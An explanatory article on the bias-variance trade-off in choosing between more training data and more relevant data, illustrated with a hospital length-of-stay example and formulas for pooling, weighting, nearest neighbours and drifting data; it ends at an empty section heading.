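# The bias-variance trade-off between more training data and more relevant training data

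## Prediction error, bias, variance and relevance

Choosing training data for a machine learning model often means choosing between a small set of examples that closely matches the cases it will be used on and a larger set that matches less well. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days each newly admitted patient will stay. It has records of 1,500 of its own past patients and could add 50,000 from other hospitals. Adding them would reduce the variance of the predictions, which means the predictions would depend less on which patients happened to be in the data. But other hospitals admit different people and have different discharge practices, so their records may also increase bias, making the predictions systematically wrong for this hospital.

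Real hospitals face much the same choice. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used a US intensive-care database of 200,859 patient encounters at 208 hospitals. For each of twelve hospitals with more than 2,000 encounters, they trained models on 1,500 patients to predict deaths, then added patients from a second hospital. The added data improved predictions for some hospitals and worsened them for others.

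A predictor is a function that takes an input x (here a patient's age, diagnosis and test results) and returns an estimate of the output y (the days of stay). An algorithm fits this function to a training set of input-output pairs. The target distribution describes how often each input, with its correct output, will occur when the predictor is in use. For the hospital, it describes future patients. The n training examples from that distribution are target data, and the m examples from any other distribution are auxiliary data. Generalisation means predicting well on new cases from the target distribution, as opposed to reproducing the training examples.

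### How squared error splits into three parts

Fix one input x. Let f(x) be the true value, meaning the average stay of all target patients with exactly those characteristics, and let f̂(x) be the prediction. A different sample of patients would have produced a different predictor, so f̂(x) is a random quantity. Let f̄(x) be its average over all the training sets that the same way of collecting data could have produced. Then:

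expected squared error at x = σ² + (f̄(x) − f(x))² + variance of f̂(x)

*Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives the full proof, which takes a few lines. The error y − f̂(x) is the sum of y − f(x), f(x) − f̄(x) and f̄(x) − f̂(x). When we square this sum and take the average, the squares of the three pieces give the three terms. The cross products average to zero because y − f(x) averages to zero independently of the training set, f̄(x) − f̂(x) averages to zero by the definition of f̄, and f(x) − f̄(x) is a constant.

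An example with invented numbers illustrates each term. Suppose patients with a certain set of characteristics stay 6 days on average, with a variance of 4. This variance is the noise, σ², which no predictor can remove because patients with identical records still stay for different lengths of time. Suppose also that we collect the training data five times under each of three policies.

| Training data | Five predictions (days) | Noise | Bias squared | Variance | Expected squared error |
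|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 own records | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Own records plus 50,000 from hospitals with slightly longer stays | 6.7, 6.8, 7.0, 7.2, 7.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.05 |
| Own records plus 50,000 from hospitals with much longer stays | 7.7, 7.8, 8.0, 8.2, 8.3 | 4 | 4 | 0.05 | 8.05 |

If the hospital uses only its own records, its predictions are right on average, but those from any single training set may be off by two days. Adding the slightly mismatched records makes predictions about a day too long but still lowers the total error, while adding the badly mismatched ones raises it. In this example, the extra records reduce the total error as long as the bias stays below about 1.4 days. In simple cases, an exact formula gives the best amount of auxiliary data to add.

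The same comparison can be made using effective sample size, which is the number of independent target examples that would give the same accuracy as the data at hand. If variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of records, the 51,500 mixed records in the middle row of the table give the same accuracy as about 2,900 of the hospital's own. In the bottom row they are equivalent to about 740, and the hospital's predictions would have been more accurate without the other 50,000.

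### From choosing a model to choosing data

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) brought the decomposition into machine learning in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They asked how flexible a model should be for a given training set. A neural network with a single hidden unit can produce only a narrow range of functions, so it is likely to be biased. A network with many hidden units can fit every training point, including the noise, and its predictions then vary widely from one training set to another.

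Nearest-neighbour methods, which average the outputs of the k training examples most similar to the new input, have the same difficulty. With k = 1, the prediction depends on one noisy example. If k equals the size of the training set, every patient gets the overall average, which hardly changes between samples but is wrong for almost every patient. Most textbooks still teach this use of the decomposition, in which the analyst keeps the data fixed and looks for the network size, amount of smoothing or k that minimises the total error.

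The equation also applies when the model is fixed and the data can be chosen. The average f̄(x) is taken over the training sets that one collection rule produces. "Take 1,500 of our own patients" is one rule, and "take 1,500 of our own and add 50,000 from elsewhere" is another, with its own average. Changing the rule can therefore change the bias even if the model stays the same. Geman and colleagues had already noted that whether an estimator is biased depends on the distribution behind the data, but in their setting the training examples and the future cases came from the same distribution.

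In an early example from protein research, *Infer global, predict local* (Posani, Rizzato and colleagues, 2023) used the decomposition to decide which related protein sequences to train on. *Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) extended the idea to laboratory measurements. Direct experiments measure the property of interest, such as an enzyme's efficiency, for a few thousand proteins at most. Mass screens cover hundreds of thousands or even millions, but they measure a proxy, such as how well cells carrying each enzyme survive, which also depends on things unrelated to the enzyme. A model trained on the direct measurements has low bias and high variance, while one trained on the screen has high bias and low variance.

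*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that a biased method is worth using only because it lowers variance, and that in almost every such case, some other possible biases would also lower variance but add more error than they remove. A hospital that could obtain 50,000 more records of its own patients would not have to choose between more data and more relevant data.

### Two kinds of shift

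Auxiliary data can differ from the target data in which inputs occur or in the correct output for a given input. If the other hospitals treat older patients, but a 70-year-old with pneumonia stays equally long everywhere, then only the inputs differ, which is called covariate shift. If the other hospitals instead keep such a patient two days longer because home nursing is scarce in their area, then the relation between input and output differs.

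Summary figures seldom show whether datasets differ in their cases or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. At one of the hospitals that Shen and colleagues studied, 1.9% of patients died, compared with 5–10% at others. Its patients may have been healthier on arrival, or similar patients may have fared better there. How the data were collected can be more informative. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives the example of estimating a tumour's volume from a scan. If researchers discard poor images, selection depends only on the image, so the relation between image and volume stays the same. If patients who received little contrast agent are less likely to enter the dataset, the relation changes, because the dose affects the image but is not one of the model's inputs.

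If the relation between input and output differs between the two sources of data, a pooled predictor (one trained on both with every example counted equally) is biased however flexible the model is. The same input has a different correct answer in each source, and the prediction falls between the two, nearer to the answer from the source with more examples. The only way to avoid this bias is to include an input that distinguishes the sources, such as the name of the hospital.

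Covariate shift is different, because its effect depends on the model. Let the truth be the curve f(x) = x², with target inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and auxiliary inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. Every output lies on the same curve, apart from random noise. A straight line cannot follow that curve, so the best line depends on where the inputs fall:

- With unlimited target data the fitted line is x − 1/6. Its average squared error over the target range, leaving out the noise, is about 0.006.
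- With unlimited auxiliary data it is 3x − 13/6. At x = 0.5, where the truth is 0.25, this line gives −0.67, and its average squared error over the target range is 1.34.
- With equal amounts of both it is 2x − 2/3, with an error of 0.089, sixteen times that of the target line.

Adding more auxiliary examples reduces the variance of the fitted line but does not remove its bias. Dockès and colleagues likewise warn that collecting more medical data from the same sources does not correct a systematic bias.

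If we replace the line with a quadratic, a + bx + cx², the model can represent the truth, and least squares gives unbiased estimates of a, b and c wherever the inputs lie. Auxiliary data alone lead to the right curve, even between 0 and 1, where they contain no examples. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves more generally that, for a large class of models that contain the truth, ordinary fitting on auxiliary data finds the optimal predictor for the target. When the model does not contain the truth, the fit that suits the training inputs can differ drastically from the one that suits the target. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this result to work by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000.

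The shift increases variance even for the quadratic, because small errors in its three coefficients have larger effects on predictions beyond the range of the training inputs. In large samples, the average squared error over the target range, again excluding noise, is 3σ²/n with n target examples and 255σ²/m with m auxiliary ones. One target example is therefore equivalent to 85 auxiliary examples, and 50,000 auxiliary examples have an effective sample size of about 590.

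A model that can represent the true function can still predict badly far from its training examples. The quadratic predicts well at x = 0.5 because three coefficients determine the whole curve. A nearest-neighbour method can approximate any smooth curve if it has examples nearby, but with none below x = 1 it would predict roughly 1 at x = 0.5, four times the true value. Greater capacity (a wider range of functions that the model can represent) protects against covariate shift where the training inputs cover the target inputs, but outside that range the model must have the right form.

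Health data from the UK Biobank, a large British cohort study, show a similar pattern. Dockès and colleagues trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked and tested them on 9,000 others with a different spread of ages. They then tried weighting the training data, counting participants more heavily if people of their age were common in the test group. Weighting helped a linear model but harmed gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many decision trees. This is probably because the flexible model had little bias to remove, so weighting mostly added variance. Both models, including the flexible one, did worse than when they trained on people with the test group's mix of ages.

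### Relevance and quality

Relevance is how closely the distribution that data was drawn from matches the target distribution in the ways that affect the predictor. Quality means freedom from mistakes, and data can have either relevance or quality without the other.

Posani and colleagues give a clear example of clean data with little relevance. They predicted how mutations affect an 82-amino-acid piece of a yeast protein by fitting a simple model to related sequences from many organisms. When they trained on all of these sequences, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.42. When they dropped every sequence that differed from the yeast protein at more than 43 positions, the correlation rose to 0.56. The dropped sequences were real proteins, and correcting errors in them would not have helped. Stricter cut-offs lowered the correlation again because too few sequences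 remained.

The opposite case is the hospital's own records with careless entries for length of stay, which are fully relevant but inaccurate. If the entries are too high as often as too low, the mistakes add variance without changing the average prediction. If clerks always round up, the mistakes add bias. Fannjiang and Listgarten use "quality" to mean both relevance and accuracy, which is common in the literature but can mislead, because cleaning a dataset doesn't make it more relevant.

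Relevance also depends on the model. In an idealised version of the protein problem, Posani and colleagues derived a squared bias proportional to the average distance between the training sequences and the protein of interest. The constant shrinks as the model captures more of the interactions between positions in the protein, reaching zero when it captures them all. Distantly related sequences that bias a simple model may therefore be useful to a richer one. But the richer model has more parameters to estimate, so its variance is higher for the same number of sequences.

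Posani and colleagues count an "effective number" of sequences that discounts near-duplicates, because ten almost identical sequences carry little more information than one. The hospital's 50,000 extra records have the same problem if they include the same patients returning month after month. Discounting duplicates corrects only for redundancy, whereas the effective sample size in the table of hospital predictions also accounts for bias.

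### Errors in classification

All of this arithmetic uses squared error. Many predictors instead output a category, such as "will be readmitted" or "will not", and their error is measured as the share of wrong predictions. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) reports considerable debate over how to define bias and variance for that measure. Heskes has since proved, in *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025), that no definition exists for it in which noise, bias and variance add up to the expected error and the variance does not depend on the correct labels.

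Lower variance can increase the error rate of a classifier. Suppose a patient will return within a month, and 40% of possible training sets yield a predictor that gets this right. The error rate for this patient is 60%. If variance fell until every training set produced the majority prediction, the error rate would rise to 100%. With squared error, lower variance cannot increase the error while the average prediction stays the same.

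Heskes notes that cross-entropy, which penalises a predictor for giving low probability to what actually happens, decomposes cleanly into bias and variance. Researchers can therefore measure the bias and variance of a neural network that classifies images by using its predicted probabilities instead of its final choices.

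## When extra data helps: an exact calculation

The simplest predictor ignores its input and always returns the average of its training outputs. A hospital would want something better, but the bias and variance of an average have exact formulas, and much of what we learn from them also applies to more complex models.

Suppose the hospital has n records of its own, whose lengths of stay vary around the true mean with variance σ². It can add m records from elsewhere with the same variance but a mean higher by Δ. All records are independent.

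### Counting every record equally

The pooled average treats all n + m records alike. A share m/(n + m) of them come from a distribution whose mean is too high by Δ, so the pooled average is too high by mΔ/(n + m). Its variance is σ²/(n + m), and its expected squared error is therefore:

(mΔ/(n + m))² + σ²/(n + m)

This leaves out the noise in a new patient's own stay.

With target data alone the error is σ²/n. Adding m records lowers the variance by σ²m/(n(n + m)), and pooling is worthwhile if this saving exceeds the squared bias. Dividing both sides by (m/(n + m))² gives the break-even rule:

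Δ² < σ²(1/n + 1/m)

As m grows, the right-hand side falls towards σ²/n. If the shift is smaller than σ/√n, which is the standard error of the target average, pooling beats the target data alone however many records the hospital adds. If the shift is larger, pooling helps only up to a certain number of added records.

If f = m/(n + m) is the auxiliary share of the data, the error is f²Δ² + (1 − f)σ²/n. This quadratic in f is lowest at f = s, where s = σ²/(2nΔ²). If s is below 1, the best number of auxiliary records is ns/(1 − s), which reduces the error by a fraction s/2 compared with using target data alone. If s is 1 or more, every additional auxiliary record helps.

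Take n = 100, σ = 1 and Δ = 0.15. If stays have a standard deviation of two days, this shift means patients elsewhere stay about seven hours longer.

| Auxiliary records added | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Equivalent number of target records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 100 |
| 29 (the best number) | 0.0011 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 | 112 |
| 80 | 0.0044 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 100 |
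| 1,000 | 0.0186 | 0.0009 | 0.0195 | 51 |
| Unlimited | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0225 | 44 |

The error falls at first because the bias starts from zero and is squared in the formula. The first auxiliary record reduces the variance by about 45 times as much as it increases the squared bias. By the 80th, the two effects have cancelled out and the error is back where it started. With 1,000 auxiliary records, pooling does about as much harm as discarding half of the hospital's own records.

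If the shift had been below 0.071, every extra record would have helped. Between 0.071 and 0.1, there is a best number of extra records to add, but even adding an unlimited number leaves the hospital no worse off than using only its own. Pooling can do harm only when the shift is above 0.1.

The squared share also appears in the theory of more realistic models. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) predicts that training on a mix of real and synthetic data gives a U-shaped error curve, whose lowest point depends on the distance between the two distributions. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most neural network training. The paper's error bound contains a "drift" term that grows with the square of the synthetic share and the squared difference between the two sources' true coefficients.

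*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) gives the pooled formula for d averages estimated together. The variance term becomes dσ²/(n + m), and Δ² becomes the sum of the squared shifts. When a model has many quantities to estimate, the total shift can be larger before pooling becomes harmful, because there is more variance to remove.

### Choosing the weights

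Pooling gives the auxiliary records an influence that depends only on how many there are. If each record shows which hospital it came from, the analyst can choose that influence instead. Let w be the weight on the auxiliary average and 1 − w the weight on the target average. The error is then:

w²(Δ² + σ²/m) + (1 − w)²σ²/n

The term Δ² + σ²/m is the squared error of the auxiliary average when it serves as an estimate of the target mean. The total is lowest when the weight on each average is inversely proportional to its own squared error, which gives w = (σ²/n)/(σ²/n + σ²/m + Δ²). The effective sample size is then:

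n + 1/(Δ²/σ² + 1/m)

With 1,000 auxiliary records, the best weight on their average is 0.30, whereas pooling them all gives it 0.91. At the best weight, each auxiliary record counts about one twenty-third as much as a target record. The effective sample size is 143 and the error is 0.0070, compared with 0.0195 for pooling all the records and 0.0089 for pooling 29, the optimal number. Discarding the rest limits the bias but loses variance reduction that weighting keeps.

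The weighted average can have a lower error than the target data alone at any shift, and the weight w doesn't have to be exactly right. The error is quadratic in w, so any weight between zero and twice the best one is an improvement. In the example, that range is zero to 0.60.

However large m becomes, the auxiliary data are equivalent to at most σ²/Δ² target records, which is 44 here. The first 44 auxiliary records are equivalent to 22 target records, and the first 1,000 to about 42. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) derived this limit in *Data enriched linear regression* and called the benefit of auxiliary data a small-sample phenomenon. Adding 44 records helps a hospital with 100 of its own a lot, but makes almost no difference to one with 10,000.

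Chen, Owen and Shi's work arose from a problem at Google, which had a small panel of randomly chosen consumers and potentially a much larger panel of volunteers. Google paid the small panel's members to share data on what they viewed online and on television. The researchers report that the most meaningful improvements came from breaking the data down into specific groups of consumers, where the small panel had few members.

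The limit also means that more auxiliary records can make up for poor quality (random noise) but not for poor relevance (a shift). Suppose the 1,000 auxiliary records contain random mistakes that double their variance. This has the same effect as halving their number, and their value falls only from 43 target records to 41. If the shift doubles to 0.3 instead, their value falls to 11.

Surveys that use language models in place of people run into the same limit. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give the example of a yes-or-no question to which 40% of people but 60% of simulated respondents would answer yes. A single human answer has a variance of 0.24 and the squared shift is 0.04, so by the formula above an unlimited supply of simulated answers is worth six human ones. But an analyst who treated the simulated answers as real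 would report a confidence interval around 60% that narrowed as more answers were added. In the paper's example, the interval no longer contains the true figure of 40% once there are about 18 simulated answers.

Jain and colleagues tested weighting on real text by training neural networks to judge whether film reviews were favourable. IMDB reviews were the target data and Rotten Tomatoes reviews were the auxiliary data. With a well-chosen weight, training on both sources consistently gave lower error than training on either alone. When all reviews counted equally, adding more auxiliary reviews could raise the error.

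### Why the data cannot settle the choice

All of these formulas depend on Δ, which the hospital does not know. The natural estimate of Δ is the observed gap between the auxiliary and target averages. The variance of this gap is σ²/n + σ²/m, which is the right-hand side of the break-even rule, so pooling starts to do harm when the shift exceeds one standard error of the gap.

An effect of one standard error is very hard to detect. At the break-even shift, the observed gap has the wrong sign in 16% of samples, and a conventional significance test at the 5% level detects the shift in only 17%. Collecting more auxiliary data hardly helps, because the standard error of the gap cannot fall below that of the target average. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* that estimating the shift is at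 least as hard as estimating the target mean. A hospital that could measure the shift precisely would therefore have enough records of its own to estimate its mean without data from other hospitals.

The table below compares five ways of using 100 target and 1,000 auxiliary records. The figures are calculated exactly or numerically for normally distributed noise with σ = 1. "Test, then pool" means pooling unless a test at the 5% significance level finds a difference. "Estimated weights" means using the best-weight formula with the observed squared gap in place of Δ².

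| Method | Error with no shift | Error with Δ = 0.15 | Error with Δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target data only | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Pool everything | 0.0009 | 0.0195 | 0.0753 |
| Test, then pool | 0.0034 | 0.0184 | 0.0198 |
| Estimated weights | 0.0052 | 0.0099 | 0.0123 |
| Best weights, if Δ were known | 0.0009 | 0.0070 | 0.0090 |

If the hospital tests for a difference before pooling, at a shift of 0.15 the test misses the difference in 70% of samples, and the hospital then pools data that nearly double its error. Estimated weights are safer, but at that shift they lose almost all of the gain that the best weights would bring, partly because the squared observed gap overestimates Δ² by about half on average.

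Chen, Owen and Shi simulated 10,000 datasets with the same sample sizes. They included several forms of cross-validation, which chooses the weight that best predicts target records held out of the fit. No method that had to learn from the data beat the target average at every shift. Among these methods, testing first had the largest maximum error and estimated weights had the smallest. The methods that gained most when the shift was small tended to lose most when it was large.

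When there is only one average to estimate, any rule that gains from auxiliary data at some shifts must lose at others. This follows from Charles Stein's 1956 proof that, in this case, no estimator has a lower squared error than the ordinary average of normally distributed data at every possible true value. *Divide-and-shrink* (Wang and Lin, 2026) proves the corresponding result for testing first, that whatever threshold the test uses, it does worse at some shift than the target data alone.

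Oberst and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 observations from each source. Estimated weights gave better results than the target data alone up to a shift of about two standard errors of the target average. Most of the methods they tried did worst at shifts of three to five standard errors, which are large enough to matter but still difficult to detect. At much larger shifts, most methods detected the difference and ignored the auxiliary data.

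Some theoretical results seem more encouraging. In *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) studied how to combine a small randomised trial of a treatment with a large set of ordinary patient records. They showed that pooling the data when the shift is below roughly σ/√n, and using the trial alone otherwise, gives the smallest possible worst-case error up to a constant factor. They also constructed an estimator that comes close to this error without knowing the shift.

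A similar result holds for federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals or phones train a model together without sharing raw data. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that, up to constant factors, one shared model is optimal when the differences between participants are below a threshold, and separate local models are optimal when they exceed it. The proof covers models whose training error has a single well-defined minimum, which excludes most neural networks.

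These results do not contradict Stein's, because they leave out constant factors, which often matter in practice. The difference between 0.0070 and 0.0100 in the table is one such factor. Chen, Zhang and Ye also showed that confidence intervals are harder to improve than estimates. Without strong prior knowledge of the shift, no valid method can produce intervals that become much shorter whenever the auxiliary data are good. The hospital might get a better estimate from the extra records, but without that knowledge it could not safely report a much shorter confidence interval.

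### Learning about the shift from elsewhere

One gap gives the hospital little information about the shift, so it needs another source. An upper limit on the shift is enough to guarantee an improvement. If doctors are confident that stays elsewhere differ by no more than 0.3, the hospital can use a weight of 0.10, which is best for a shift of exactly 0.3. If the shift is smaller, the best weight is higher, so 0.10 still beats using the target data alone. For a true shift of 0.15, the error is 0.0083. The ideal weight would reduce it to 0.0070, but the hospital would have to rely on a noisy estimate of the shift to choose that weight.

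Information can also come from estimating several quantities together. Moving an estimate part of the way towards some other value is called shrinkage, and the weighted average shrinks the target average towards the auxiliary one. Stein's result about a single average does not extend to three or more. With d averages, the James–Stein estimator gives the auxiliary averages a weight of

(d − 2)(σ²/n) / (sum of the squared gaps)

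up to a maximum of 1. If the noise is normal, its total squared error is lower than that of the target averages whatever the shifts are. Jain and colleagues trace the benefit of weighted training to this result, known as Stein's paradox. It seems paradoxical because the guarantee holds even when the auxiliary data have nothing to do with the target.

Suppose the hospital has ten departments, each with 100 records of its own, 1,000 auxiliary records and a shift of 0.15 in one direction or the other. The squared gaps sum to 0.335 on average, and for that sum the formula gives a weight of 0.24, close to the ideal 0.30. A single department's squared gap could easily be near zero or several times Δ², but summing ten of them averages out much of this noise and shows how far apart the two sources typically are.

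The guarantee covers the total error across departments, but as Oberst and colleagues note, the estimate for any particular department may still get worse. A hospital that cares about all ten equally can accept this. If it will use only the maternity ward's figure, it faces the same problem as when estimating a single average.

Chen, Owen and Shi extended the idea to linear regression. They fitted separate coefficients to the two datasets and penalised differences between them, with a stronger penalty pulling the fits closer together. They proved that a closely related weighted estimator always beats using the target data alone when there are at least five coefficients, enough target data to estimate the noise, and normally distributed errors. The gain can be large when the sources agree. In one simulation with ten coefficients and no shift, using only the target data gave 3.2 times the error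 of the ideal penalty, while a penalty chosen from the data gave 1.15 times.

Wang and Lin's method offers a similar guarantee for a wider range of problems. It needs only summary statistics from the other source, such as published coefficients, which is useful because hospitals often cannot share individual records. It also allows the external study to have measured a somewhat different quantity. The proof assumes that the estimates are normally distributed with known variances, which is usually a reasonable approximation in large samples.

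Huang and colleagues learn about the shift from past survey questions. They have the language model answer questions that people have already answered, and check how many simulated answers they can use before the resulting confidence intervals miss the human averages too often. They then use that number for a new question. This works only if the new question resembles the old ones, because the simulated answers would not reveal an unusually large shift. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) aims to choose the number and the weight of simulated answers together, and notes that no general way of doing this from data had existed.

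### From averages to classification

The same formulas apply almost unchanged to a simple classifier. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) considers two equally common classes with a single numerical input. In the target distribution, inputs from the two classes follow normal distributions centred at −μ and +μ, each with standard deviation σ. In the auxiliary data, both centres are higher by Δ.

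The calculation uses Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that in this case places a cut-off halfway between the two class averages and assigns every input above it to the upper class. If the n target and m auxiliary examples are split equally between the classes, the cut-off has mean b = mΔ/(n + m) and variance v = σ²/(n + m). The ideal cut-off is zero, so the estimated cut-off has expected squared error b² + v, the same as that of the pooled average.

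The error rate on target cases is:

½[Φ((b − μ)/√(σ² + v)) + Φ((−b − μ)/√(σ² + v))]

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term covers members of the upper class that fall below the cut-off, and the second covers members of the lower class that fall above it.

De Silva and colleagues set μ = 5, σ = 10 and n = 100. The classes overlap so much that even the ideal cut-off misclassifies 30.85% of cases. With Δ = 1.6, the error rate is 30.94% without auxiliary data. It falls to 30.93% with about 24 auxiliary examples, returns to its starting level at 64 and approaches 31.08% as more are added. They give the best number as 28, but their formula produces that number when Δ = 1.5. The Δ = 1.5 case is the hospital example with every quantity multiplied by ten.

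The dip is only a hundredth of a percentage point, because most errors come from the overlap between the classes and a slightly misplaced cut-off changes few decisions. Better training data could remove only 0.09 percentage points of error. The best amount of auxiliary data cuts that avoidable error by about a tenth, while unlimited auxiliary data make it two and a half times as large. The example shows that the same auxiliary source can help in small amounts and harm in large ones, but it gives little reason to expect big gains from tuning the amount. De Silva and colleagues also saw the error fall and then rise in neural networks trained on images.

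The dip in error shrinks as the target sample grows. With these values of Δ and σ, every auxiliary example helps if n is below 20, and pooling can't do worse than using the target data alone until n reaches about 40. At n = 100 the best auxiliary sample removes a tenth of the avoidable error, and at n = 1,000 it removes a hundredth. The best number of auxiliary examples stays close to 20 between these two values of n, so they make up a shrinking share of the data. The harm from adding too many doesn't shrink in the same way, because a large enough auxiliary sample always pulls the cut-off towards Δ. On a graph for a large n, the error therefore seems only to rise as auxiliary examples are added.

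The formulas contain n only in the combination nΔ²/σ², so what counts as a large n depends on the noise and the shift. A noisier problem needs more target data before auxiliary data stop helping. De Silva and colleagues show a dip in the error rate at n = 500 when the classes overlap more heavily. If the learner knows which examples are auxiliary and chooses the best weight, the rise disappears and the error rate stays below that of the target data alone, as it did for the weighted average.

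More flexible classifiers can also benefit from auxiliary data at larger sample sizes. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) compares training on real data alone with training on real and synthetic data when one class is rare. For a fixed model, the error from real data alone shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while synthetic data leave a bias that remains however large n becomes. A deep network may have so much capacity relative to n that its variance still contributes more error than this bias, so adding synthetic examples can reduce the total error.

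## Choosing the relevant data for each new input

Giving a whole auxiliary source a single weight treats all its records as equally relevant. But a hospital that admits mostly older people may have excellent records for predicting an 80-year-old's length of stay and almost none that help with a 20-year-old's. Many methods therefore judge the relevance of each example separately. Some do this again for each prediction, and systems that rank web documents by their similarity to a target text use a similar idea.

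### Averaging the nearest examples

k-nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the outputs of the k most similar examples, has an exact error formula. If the inputs of those examples are x₁ to x_k and each output has independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared error at x is:

σ² + (average of f(x₁), …, f(x_k) − f(x))² + σ²/k

The middle term is the squared bias, which arises because the neighbours' true values differ from the true value at x. A larger k brings in more distant examples, which lower the variance but add bias. They therefore act like auxiliary data for this x, even if they come from the target distribution.

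In this example, f(x) = x², σ = 0.1, and the 100 training examples are at x = 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The table shows the error at x = 0.5, excluding the noise in the new case.

| k | Distance to furthest neighbour | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 9 | 0.04 | below 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 33 (the best number) | 0.16 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
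| 65 | 0.32 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
| 99 | 0.49 | 0.0067 | 0.0001 | 0.0068 |

The best k is as high as 33 because neighbours on the left have lower outputs and neighbours on the right have higher ones, so the differences nearly cancel. At x = 1 all the neighbours lie on one side, so the differences don't cancel and the best k is only 4. Averaging 33 neighbours there would give about 0.71 instead of 1.

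No single k suits every input, and the problem is worse where examples are sparse. *Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression* (2019) analyses a method that adapts k to the input. In one case, there is one input variable and it follows an exponential distribution, which has a long, thinly populated tail. With N examples, the squared error falls as N^(−1/2) if k is the same everywhere and as N^(−0.8) if k adapts. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many examples with a fixed k and about 18 times as many with an adaptive one.

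### Why close examples become scarce

The best k also depends on how many input variables there are. Suppose n examples are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 and d dimensions, one for each variable. A smaller cube containing k of them has a volume of about k/n, so its sides have length (k/n)^(1/d). If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the bias is at most about L(k/n)^(1/d), and the excess error is at most about:

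L²(k/n)^(2/d) + σ²/k

The first term rises with k and the second falls. *Minimum discrepancy principle strategy for choosing k in k-NN regression* (2020) describes the usual way to find the best k, which is to set the two equal. This gives:

k = (σ²/L²)^(d/(d+2)) · n^(2/(d+2))

The squared error then falls in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)). *Nearest neighbor empirical processes* (2021) notes that this choice of k achieves the best possible rate for functions with a limited slope, citing a 1982 result by Stone. The error falls more slowly for rougher functions. *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor estimators with the smoother regression function* (2011) gives the general rate as n^(−2p/(2p+d)), where p measures smoothness and equals 1 for functions with a limited slope.

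| Input variables | Share of each variable's range needed to include 1% of examples | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 10% | 4 times |
| 10 | 63% | 64 times |
| 20 | 79% | about 2,000 times |

If our hospital describes its 1,500 patients by ten variables, the 15 patients nearest to a new one fill a cube that spans 63% of the range of each variable, so they may differ from the new patient by decades in age. *Overview of Supervised Learning*, a set of lecture slides based on a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, warns that in high dimensions we cannot count on a large training set to contain plenty of close examples to average.

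### Recent data when the truth drifts

Examples can also be distant in time. Suppose the true average changes by δ from one observation to the next, and we estimate its current value by averaging the last w observations. Those observations are about w/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the truth by about δw/2. Its expected squared error is roughly:

(δw/2)² + σ²/w

The error is lowest at w = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3). For σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the best window is 27 steps, with an error of 0.055, compared with 0.20 for a window of 5 steps and 0.26 for a window of 100. At the best window, the variance is always twice the squared bias, and the effective sample size is two-thirds of the window, which is 18 observations here regardless of how much more history is available.

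A hospital's own old records may therefore be less relevant than they look. Suppose lengths of stay have a standard deviation of two days and their average falls by one day every 1,000 patients. The hospital would then estimate the current average most accurately from its last 200 patients. Averaging all 1,500 of its records would be no more accurate than averaging seven current patients.

Because of the cube root, the window doesn't have to be chosen very precisely. A hospital that misjudged the speed of the drift by a factor of two would choose a window about 1.6 times too long or too short, which would increase the error by about a quarter at most.

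*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes the same trade-off for classifiers. If the distribution changes by at most δ per step, training on the r most recent examples gives an error bound of order √(ν/r) + rδ, where ν is the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model's capacity. The r that minimizes this bound is of order (ν/δ²)^(1/3). Capacity takes the place of the noise variance, so a more flexible classifier needs a longer window, which includes older data.

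Earlier methods needed a known limit on the drift, but Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm does not. It starts with the latest example and compares the last r examples with the last 2r. If the two sets differ by no more than chance could explain, it doubles the window, and otherwise it stops. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, its error bound is within a constant factor of the best bound possible if the drift were known. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) applies a similar rule to estimating how often each of several categories occurs, and estimates from the data how large the chance error could be.

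The constant factor matters here, as it did when the hospital estimated a shift between sources. Suppose the hospital doubles its window until the two averages differ by more than three standard errors. If the drift is one day per 1,000 patients, it will usually stop at 512 patients, where the error is about 2.4 times the minimum. The drift already does harm at shorter windows, but the hospital cannot yet distinguish it from noise.

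### Weighting examples by how common their inputs are

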